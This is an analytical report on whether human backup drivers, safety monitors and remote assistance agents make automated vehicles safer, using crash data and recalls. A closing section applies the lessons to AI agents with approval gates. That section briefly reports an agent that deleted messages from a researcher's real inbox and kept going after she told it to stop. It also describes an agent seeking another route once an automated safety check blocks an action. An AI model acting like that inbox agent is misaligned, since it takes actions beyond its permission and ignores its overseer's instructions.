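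Nobody has published a rate of driverless cars blocking emergency vehicles that would allow a comparison with human drivers. Such a rate would have to include the minutes of delay as well as the number of blockages, because a car that moves after ten seconds does much less harm than one that waits half an hour for a recovery crew.

### How little is known about other companies

Waymo's results can't be extended to other robotaxis, because each company has its own sensors, software and rules for when a car is ready to drive without a person. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), most other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can know how often their cars crash.

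The IIHS researchers counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in nine of them, but had no matching mileage to calculate a crash rate. Tesla's robotaxis had driven roughly two million driverless miles by September 2026. That is too few to measure how often they have serious-injury crashes, since average drivers would have less than one over that distance.

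Ten of Zoox's 53 crashes in the IIHS sample were among the 159 that were potentially police-reportable. All the driverless crashes in that group were Waymo's or Cruise's, so Zoox's ten happened with a person in the car who could take over, though the operator type may be unrecorded for one of them. These crashes provide almost no evidence about how safely Zoox's cars drive with nobody to correct them.

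## What do the people behind driverless cars do?

Nobody inside a driverless car can correct its mistakes, but the companies that run these cars employ people who help remotely. In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven companies about this work. Their replies describe staff who respond to help requests from many cars, which is a different job from watching one car for a rare mistake.

### How a car gets help

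Suppose a robotaxi's lane is blocked outside a hotel, and its software can't choose a way around. The car slows or stops and sends a question and live video to a remote assistance centre. Software assigns the question to a free agent, who looks at the scene and answers the question, approves the car's own plan or suggests another path. The car checks a suggested path against what its sensors currently detect, and can follow it, wait or reject it. The agent is then free for the next question, which may come from a different city.

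The car does all the driving throughout this exchange, and it has to handle the situation by itself if nobody answers. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, expects a lorry that gets no answer to make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

Waymo's cars sometimes request advice even when they could confidently proceed without it. In its reply to the senator, Waymo gives the average wait for an answer only as "a matter of seconds" and says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

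Remote staff also check whether cabins are clean, deal with the police and arrange tows. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network. Both the video and the operator's commands arrive late. At 30 mph, a delay of a quarter of a second each way adds 6.7 metres to the distance the car covers while the operator reacts. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The same delay hardly matters if a car has stopped to wait for advice.

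The table shows what three robotaxi companies told the senator's office in early 2026.

| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where remote staff work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | United States | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Agents on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Can they move the car directly? | Only to prompt a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which they had never done outside training | No | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
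| Network delay | Typically 150 ms one way from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | 333 ms at worst | Not disclosed |
| How often cars ask for help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Tesla's operators may drive a car remotely only after every other option has failed, and they must start when it is stopped or barely moving. Remote driving lets Tesla move a stranded car without waiting for a recovery crew. At 10 mph, a car travels 2.2 metres during a total delay of half a second, so low speed removes much of the danger.

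Tesla seems to have used remote staff differently when it launched its Austin service in June 2025. Reuters reports that, in addition to a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, some staff watched the cars remotely and could take control. Former employees saw videos of remote monitors taking over. By March 2026, Tesla told the senator that its remote operators connected to a car only when its software assigned them a request for help. The change matters because someone who watches remotely for mistakes has the same trouble staying alert as a supervising driver, and must also deal with a network delay.

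Markey's office also objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents. One objection is that their network delay is two thirds longer than that of the US staff, but the extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds. A more serious objection is that these agents need only a Philippine driving licence, even though they may have to judge what US traffic law requires. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to its US staff.

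### How much human attention the cars get

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars ask for help. Waymo argues that the number would be a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because most requests never need an answer. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but the senator had also asked how often a person's input changed what the car did, and Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret.

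Waymo's staffing does limit how much attention its remote agents can give, though. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week at the time, so agents could spend at most about 11 seconds per mile on average, or less than two minutes per paid trip. A supervising driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time, which at 20 mph is three minutes per mile. Remote agents therefore gave Waymo's cars at most about 6% as much attention, and probably much less, since they spend part of their shifts waiting for questions.

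Cruise was more open about its cars' requests for help. In November 2023, after its San Francisco crash, the company said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and sent a request every four or five miles. If Waymo's cars sent requests that often, each of the 70 agents would get one about every 48 seconds. The agents could keep up if most answers took a few seconds, but they would have limited capacity to handle a sudden increase.

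According to a letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, a former Waymo remote operator said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. These figures may measure different things, because a car can take advice from a remote operator without switching off its automated driving.

The need for help probably falls as the software improves. Waymo says its cars now request help less often per mile, but gives no numbers. Motional, which is developing robotaxis in Las Vegas, says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. This suggests that its cars learned to get around such obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

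Senator Markey plans to introduce a bill that would set standards for remote staff and require companies to report on their use of these staff, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district recorded 19 cases in which a Waymo car illegally passed one of its buses. In one of them, a student was still in the road, according to The Robot Report.

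Waymo attributed a series of these violations to its software. Its cars are supposed to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a release in August 2025, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo links 12 citations to this fault, all from before November 15, and doesn't mention remote staff. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17.

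A remote agent did play a part in a later case, which the NTSB is investigating as HWY26FH007. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

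The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied. Nobody was hurt.

Unlike a supervising driver, this agent was asked directly about the signals and didn't have to take over within seconds, because the car had already stopped. The agent still answered wrongly, which made the situation worse because the car had been right to stop.

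The NTSB hasn't explained the mistake or said what the agent could see. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff wasn't the cause. An ordinary network delay probably wasn't the cause either, because the stop arms were still out after the agent answered.

Expectation may have contributed. If most of the buses that agents are asked about have no active signals, "no" will usually be the right answer and agents may come to expect it, much as people in vigilance experiments come to expect no target. Time pressure may have contributed too, since Waymo assesses its agents on speed as well as accuracy. Nobody outside the company knows how often the right answer to this question is "yes", or how often agents get it wrong.

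Waymo and the other companies say that their cars can reject unsafe advice. If an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. This protection was more limited in the Austin case, because the car requested help with the bus when its software could not determine with confidence whether the signals were active. It therefore had less information to check the agent's answer against.

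Waymo could make such mistakes less dangerous by keeping the car stopped until a second agent had confirmed a "no". A wrong "yes" would only keep the car waiting for perhaps a minute, but a wrong "no" could lead it to hit a child. If each agent wrongly answered "no" once in 200 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so only once in 40,000 times. The benefit would be smaller if unclear video misled them both.

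The January case came after the software fix, and the NTSB is investigating a later pass in Austin on March 25 (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the fix (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The agency has not yet established what caused them, so it is unclear whether wrong answers from remote staff are a common cause or January 12 was an exception.

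### When many cars ask at once

Seventy agents can support 3,000 cars only if few need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

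Waymo has confirmed that a surge of requests was part of the problem. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over and park. It hasn't published how many requests the cars made or how long they waited.

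A backlog can grow quickly once questions arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 70 agents take 20 seconds per question, so together they can answer 210 a minute. If 300 questions arrive each minute, the queue grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, 900 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue will wait more than four minutes. The actual capacity may be lower, because Waymo's agents can answer only the types of question they are certified to answer.

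Stopped cars can also cause new requests by blocking other cars. Some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo responded to the backlog by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should lead to fewer requests, but it also removes some human checks. That can be safer when answers are slow, because a confirmation is worth requesting only if it is likely to prevent more harm than the wait causes. A car that blocks a junction for several minutes can do a lot of harm.

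Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them or reduce the number of robotaxis available for rides. That should help when demand for assistance rises gradually. It would help less in a sudden power cut, because cars already on the road would still need assistance.

Crash reports leave out incidents like these, so in a June 2026 letter the Office of Senator Markey asked NHTSA to make companies also report unplanned stops, traffic violations and interference with emergency vehicles. Those reports would capture many failures of remote assistance.

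### Failures that never reach a person

In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into motorway work zones six times. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the work zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

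Remote staff can't help with a work zone that the car hasn't recognised, because the car won't send them a request about it. A supervising driver might have seen the cones and braked without being prompted, though the experiments and crash investigations show that drivers can't be relied on to do so.

Better agents can't make up for cars that fail to ask for help. If cars ask in 90% of the situations in which they would otherwise make a dangerous mistake, and agents answer 99% of those requests correctly, 10.9% of the mistakes go uncorrected. Perfect agents would reduce that only to 10%. If the cars asked in 99% of those situations, the figure would fall to about 2% with no improvement in the agents.

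Detecting a hazard isn't always enough, either. In another recall, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be impassable (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

In June, Waymo updated its software to recognise freeway work zones better and to slow down if a car might be in one. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had already entered one. But on November 17 California ordered Waymo off its freeways after further encounters with work zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes and might not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety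 Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo could set its cars to request help at a lower level of uncertainty. Agents would then catch more of the software's mistakes, but they would also get more unnecessary requests, so the company would need more agents to avoid another backlog like the one in San Francisco. A lower threshold would not help when the software assigned high confidence to a wrong decision.

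## Did removing the human make driving safer?

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than ordinary drivers, while the best evidence on supervised systems suggests a modest benefit or none. Removing a human who might supervise badly could explain this gap, but so could the many other differences between Waymo's cars and supervised ones. In particular, a car that can drive without a human backup may simply be a better machine.

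### Why the two crash records can't be ranked

Airbag crashes are the closest thing to a common measure. Away from highways, cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had 0.34 major collisions per million miles in the company's 2025 data. Waymo's driverless cars had a slightly lower rate, with 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles through June 2026. The Teslas' overall rate was lower still, at 0.20, but 63% of their miles were on highways, where Waymo has driven little. Waymo also counts crashes in which only the other vehicle's airbag deployed, and its cars drive in dense districts where crashes are frequent. Adjusting for both would probably increase Waymo's advantage away from highways, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

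Even a perfect adjustment for differences in roads wouldn't isolate the human driver's effect on safety, because the cars and the way they are run also differ. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and they follow detailed maps of limited areas. Teslas rely on cameras, and their owners can use driver assistance almost anywhere. Waymo's staff maintain its cars and can take the whole fleet off the road, as they did during the San Francisco power cut, while a private owner might drive in a storm with worn tyres and a dirty camera.

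In *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation*, Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2024) pooled official reports of 1,001 crashes of Level 2 cars and 548 of Level 4 cars. Two thirds of the Level 2 crashes happened on highways, while 94% of the Level 4 crashes happened in more urban settings. The severity of injuries was associated with the weather, the type of driver, the car's age and mileage, and whether the impact was at the front or rear.

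That analysis can help explain why some crashes hurt people more than others. It can't show how often either kind of car crashes, because the reports don't include the miles driven without a crash. It also can't show which kind has milder crashes, because the reporting rules differed. The Level 2 reports came from NHTSA, which asked only for the more serious crashes. The Level 4 reports came from California, which required companies testing such cars to report any crash that damaged property. Suppose two equally safe systems each have 100 crashes, ten of which send someone to hospital. If one maker reports only those ten and the other reports all 100, then 100% of the first maker's reported crashes will have sent someone to hospital, compared with 10% of the second's.

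The California reports also go back to 2014, and many of the cars had a test operator at the wheel. A "Level 4" car in this data set may therefore have had a human who could take over.

Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, pooled more than 2,500 of NHTSA's reports. They used software to sort the crashes into four groups and then to find circumstances that often occurred together. Most of the crashes happened between 2 p.m. and 7 p.m., which the paper calls a hotspot, but many people drive at that time. Without knowing how many miles the cars covered in each hour, one can't tell whether the risk per mile was higher then. Engineers could use such patterns to choose what to test, but not to determine whether a human backup helps.

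### When removing the human helps

A little arithmetic makes clear what the evidence would have to show. Let r be the rate of dangerous machine failures, meaning those that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. Let m be the human's miss rate, and h the rate of crashes that the human adds. Then

with a human: harm = r × m + h

without a human: harm = r

A person can add harm by overriding a car that was driving correctly, as when Autopilot drivers cancelled the steering without noticing. Misplaced trust can also add harm, for instance when someone sets off drunk because they expect the car to steer. But if that trust makes the driver miss a failure, the crash already counts under m and shouldn't be counted again under h.

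Removing the human from an unchanged system reduces harm only if

h > r × (1 − m).

Removing the human makes driving safer only if the human causes more crashes than they prevent. If the machine is poor, even a mediocre backup easily prevents more than they cause. For example, if a car fails dangerously ten times per million miles and its driver catches half the failures, removing the driver helps only if the driver causes more than five crashes per million miles.

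The crashes that a human adds, h, are part of the car's total with the human aboard, so h can't be larger than that total. If the human prevents more crashes than the car still has, removing the human can't reduce crashes.

All of this assumes that r and m stay the same, and in practice both can change.

The failure rate can fall because a company has to meet a stricter standard before it removes the human. If we ignore h, a supervised car whose driver misses one failure in 100 can fail 100 times as often as a driverless car and still have the same crash rate. A company can meet the driverless standard by improving the machine or by restricting it to easier roads and better weather, which leaves the hardest miles to people. Either way, driverless cars should have a much lower r than supervised cars, and their good record partly reflects the standard the company had to meet before removing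 the human. A company can also remove the human too early, as Cruise did.

As r falls, m tends to rise, because people are worse at catching rarer failures. The table uses the miss rates of the hypothetical driver from the discussion of vigilance. The other assumptions are that the car seems to hesitate once every 100 miles and that the driver adds 0.5 crashes per million miles.

| Dangerous failures per million miles | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million miles with the driver | Crashes per million miles without |
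|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 16.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 56% | 6.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.4 | 1 |

In the last row, the driver still catches one failure in ten but does more harm than good, despite being no more careless about overrides than before. The machine has become 100 times more reliable, and the number of crashes the driver prevents has fallen more than 800-fold, from 84 per million miles to 0.1.

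The crossover might come later than this, because a driver who rarely intervenes has fewer chances to make a mistake by intervening. It might also come sooner, if people misuse a car more as they come to trust it. Only evidence from particular systems can show which side of the crossover a given car is on.

### What Waymo's operators prevented

Waymo has come closest to measuring how many crashes a human backup prevents. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact that Waymo's cars had during 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019, down to a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. It also covers 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020, and estimates what would have happened if the operators had never taken over.

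To do that, they took the car's position, speed and sensor recordings at the moment an operator switched off the automation. They ran the same version of the software from that point to predict what the car would have done over the next few seconds. Then they checked whether the car's predicted path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path.

An overlap did not necessarily mean a crash, because the other person might have reacted to the car's different behaviour. For example, if an operator had accelerated where the software would have braked, the driver behind would have seen the software's braking light up the brake lights and slowed down. In such cases the researchers replaced the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve, then checked again for contact and estimated how severe it would have been. In more than 99.9% of the cases where an operator switched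 off the automation, there was no simulated contact.

The cars actually touched something 20 times. In two of those cases an operator had already taken over, and the simulation predicted a somewhat harder impact without the operator. The paper counts these two by their simulated outcome, so it reports 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. The operators therefore averted 27 contacts and softened two.

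| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as a car turning across another's path | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe between cars going the same way | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

Of the 20 real contacts, one happened in driverless mode and 19 happened with an operator aboard, a rate of 3.1 per million miles. According to the simulation, the same software would have had 46 contacts without the operators, or 7.5 per million miles. By that estimate, the operators prevented 4.4 contacts per million miles, more than the 3.1 that still occurred. So even if the operators had caused all 19, removing them from cars running the 2019 software would have led to more contacts.

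The operators failed to prevent 41% of the contacts overall, but that is a poor measure of their skill. In all the actual rear-end contacts, another driver ran into the Waymo, often while it was stopped for traffic lights, which an operator can do very little about. Excluding rear-end contacts, the operators failed to prevent between 13% and 19%, depending on the types of the two contacts they softened. Human backup seems much more useful when the danger comes from the front or side.

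In nearly all of the contacts, someone else had broken a rule or driven badly, so most of these "failures" weren't blunders by the machine. The operators often compensated for other people's mistakes when the software wouldn't have avoided contact in time.

### How far to trust the simulation

Nobody can check whether the simulated outcomes match what would have happened. In the model, each driver or pedestrian had a single fixed response, but real people vary. In the simulated head-on crash, a car was coming the wrong way at night. The Waymo would have stopped in its lane, and the researchers assumed that the other driver, who seemed badly impaired or tired, would have kept going and hit it at 29 mph. The crash would not have happened if that driver had swerved. Some near misses in the simulation might also have been crashes if the other driver had been looking at a phone.

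Waymo also built the models and kept the data. Lin and colleagues point out that the company with the best access to the evidence often has an interest in the conclusion. Waymo had a reason to want few simulated contacts, since they reflect badly on its software. Any bias would probably have made the operators look less useful than they were.

The results shouldn't be extended to ordinary motorists, because Waymo chose backup drivers with good driving records and trained them in defensive driving and the risks of fatigue. It also restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect them to avoid collisions better than someone driving a normal car.

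The driverless part of the record is too small to be very useful. It contains one contact in 65,000 miles, or 15 per million, about five times the rate with operators. But the researchers ended the driverless period in September 2020 so that it would include that contact, which makes the rate look higher than if they had chosen the end date in advance. The contact occurred when another car hit the Waymo from behind as the Waymo slowed down, and an operator probably couldn't have prevented it.

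### The operator in Tempe

Waymo's operators were good backups on the whole, but an Uber operator failed to prevent a crash on the night of March 18, 2018, when a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's investigation, the operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

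The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but waited another second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent needless hard braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

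The operator missed this one failure, so the miss rate was 100%. But the crash isn't evidence that the operator added harm in the sense of h, because the same car would presumably have hit Herzberg with nobody in it.

The Tempe crash is better evidence that a human backup can allow a company to run a worse machine. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving, and it relied on the operator to handle emergencies. It could not responsibly have run that car without an operator. Having one on board made the high failure rate seem acceptable, but this depended on the operator watching the road. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and managers rarely reviewed recordings from the camera facing the operator.

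The formula leaves out this effect if r is held constant. A person who catches half of a machine's failures reduces harm, unless the company responds by releasing a machine that fails more than twice as often.

### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service looks like a before-and-after test. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car, and Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. NHTSA last changed its reporting thresholds for robotaxis just before the service opened, so the same thresholds applied throughout.

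Tesla removed the human monitors from its robotaxis gradually. In March 2026 it still ran only one unsupervised car at a time, in a small part of its Austin service area, according to Electrek (2026). The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in the robotaxis by late July, including 380,000 without a monitor. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) puts the driverless total at a million miles by September 3. It reached nearly two million by the end of that month.

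Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted the crashes in the federal filings and found 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). Fortune (2026) had earlier counted 14 crashes up to mid-January, over an estimated 800,000 miles. The table shows the rates these figures imply.

| | With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | With monitors, all reported crashes | Without monitors, to September 2026 |
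|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| Miles | About 800,000 | About 2.1 million by July | About 2 million |
| Miles per crash | 57,000 | 112,000 | 83,000 |

Removing the monitors seems to have cut the crash rate by about 31% compared with the earlier monitored period, but to have raised it by about a third compared with all the monitored miles. Neither result means much. The 2.1 million miles seem to include driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's cars run Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with a safety driver, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). If Tesla reports crashes there as Level 2 crashes, they may be missing from the count of 19, which would make the monitored cars look safer than they were.

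The 800,000-mile figure may be too low because it is estimated from a chart of paid miles, and cars also drive without passengers. If the real distance was twice as large, the early monitored cars would have crashed only once every 114,000 miles. Even if the mileage figures were exact, a 31% difference based on 14 and 24 crashes could easily be due to chance.

While Tesla was removing monitors, it also updated the software, expanded to new cities and introduced the Cybercab. It presumably removed monitors first where it expected the cars to do well. Any of these could have changed the crash rate, even if removing the monitors had no effect.

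Motorhead describes a surge in driverless crashes, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the cars had nine crashes in roughly 400,000 miles through July and six in about a million miles in September, so the rate per mile seems to have fallen sharply. Late reports could still raise the September crash count.

Newer figures don't settle whether removing the human made driving safer. The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but Tesla doesn't break down its mileage by model. Its driverless cars covered as many as 558,000 miles a week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). In early December, the company announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million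 Autonomous Miles* that it's unclear whether this includes miles with a monitor. At October's pace, Tesla should soon have enough driverless miles to calculate a meaningful rate of injury crashes.

### The wrong human comparison

Several reports have compared Tesla's crashes with those of ordinary drivers. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine robotaxi crashes in about 500,000 miles, against one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes the robotaxis look nine times worse. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* found a similar gap using the 14 crashes, but noted that the human figure covers only crashes reported to police.

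Tesla's 14 crashes include two in which a car backed into a fixed object at 1 or 2 mph. Of the robotaxi crashes they studied, the IIHS researchers judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% to the police. If the same share applies to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, were comparable with police-reported ones.

The human figure also needs correcting, because it counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Per vehicle, the rate is about 3.3 crashes per million miles, or one every 300,000 miles. On this rough estimate, Tesla's monitored robotaxis crashed about as often as average drivers, rather than nine times as often. But the estimate is based on only three crashes, so Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the human rate to three times it. Tesla's crashes may also differ from the ones IIHS studied.

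Electrek is also right that the monitors presumably prevented some crashes, so the machine's own failure rate was higher than the reported crash rate.

In July, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 driverless miles, according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The federal filings list about nine driverless crashes through that month. Some were clearly not the car's fault. In both incidents Tesla reported for June, a human driver hit a stationary robotaxi, according to EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026). But "notable" has no fixed meaning, so Tesla's claim can't be compared with anyone else's record.

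Human backup also added harm in some of the crashes in the filings. Motorhead counted five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one from July 2025, in which a monitor asked for help and the remote operator sped up and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. Without the remote operators, Tesla would have avoided these crashes but left stranded cars in the road until somebody came to move them.

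### Was the human harmful, or was the machine good enough?

If human backups mainly do harm, removing them should make driving safer even when the machine stays the same. Tesla's remote operators have certainly done some harm, as have Autopilot drivers who accidentally cancelled the steering. But crash reports can't show how many crashes people prevented. Schwall and colleagues estimated that the operators in their study prevented more contacts than actually occurred.

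The record better fits the explanation that the machine improved. In 2019, Waymo's cars had two airbag crashes in 6.1 million miles with operators aboard, or 0.33 per million miles. The simulation predicted another five without the operators, which would have raised the rate to 1.15. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had a rate of 0.29, about as good as the 2019 rate with trained operators. The 0.33 is only a rough estimate because it is based on two crashes. But the 2019 miles were on suburban roads with limits of 45 mph or less, and the cars have since moved into much denser traffic, so the machine has probably improved more than these rates suggest.

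Removing the human may have helped indirectly, by forcing Waymo to reach that standard. It is hard to tell how much, because Waymo also had years of further development, a lot of money and expensive sensors. Cruise was under the same pressure and still put cars on the road with a serious fault, so the pressure isn't enough on its own.

A backup who was useful in 2019 could be harmful in a Waymo today. Suppose an attentive person could prevent half of Waymo's present airbag crashes, which is a generous assumption given how many crashes other drivers cause. That would prevent about 0.15 crashes per million miles. If the same person switched off the automation for a tenth of the miles and drove about as safely as an average driver, who has about 1.6 airbag crashes per million miles in the places Waymo operates, that would add about 0.13 crashes per million miles and nearly cancel the benefit.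 Waymo has not published a newer version of its simulation, so whether a backup now does more harm than good remains a guess.

With Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the cars Tesla sells have about 0.20 major collisions per million miles, or one every five million miles. The drivers can't be causing more than that, so removing them would make the cars safer only if they prevent fewer than one major collision over that distance. Judging by the complaints about red lights and oncoming lanes, the drivers very likely prevent more, even though they miss some failures.

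The companies' caution also suggests that they didn't think removing the human made driving safer. In early 2020, only 5% to 10% of Waymo's rides around Phoenix were driverless, and Tesla started with a single driverless car. Regulation and fear of bad publicity explain some of this caution, but a company that believed its operators caused more crashes than they prevented would have had a strong reason to remove them all at once.

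## How far do these lessons apply to AI agents that need approval?

Makers of AI agents are also deciding how long to rely on a human backup. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run programs, edit files, send email or spend money as well as write text. Many agents have approval gates, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. Like a supervising driver, that person backs up a machine that is usually right.

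### What happens at an approval gate

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a well-documented example. In manual mode, it can read and search files without asking, but it asks for approval before changing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user therefore can't start a large task and walk away.

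The person approving an agent's action often sees very little information about it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval prompts in commercial products and finds that most show only the raw command, on a single line. Prompts for file edits tend to be more informative because they show what would change. Some agents, such as Devin, ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Many agents also let the user approve a type of action for the rest of the session or longer.

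An agent that asks for approval waits if nobody answers. Since August 2026, however, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, an AI model acting as an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it has no way to ask, it shuts down, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. A Level 4 car that gets stuck also stops by itself, but a stopped agent seldom gets in anyone's way.

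An approval gate works only if software enforces it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop. Apart from her instructions, nothing prevented the agent from acting before she answered.

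### Which driving job each arrangement resembles

Several authors compare AI agents to cars. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, an explainer for programmers, compares a coding agent that submits its work for review to a car that handles the highway but asks a person to take over at tricky intersections. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests adapting the SAE levels to agents in general. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) proposes such a scale, on which a Level 3 agent decides when to hand control back.

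*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The SAE levels separate autonomy from ability in the same way.

For human backup, it is more useful to compare jobs than levels.

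| On the road | With an agent | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | A user who lets the agent run and interrupts it | Notice a mistake without being asked |
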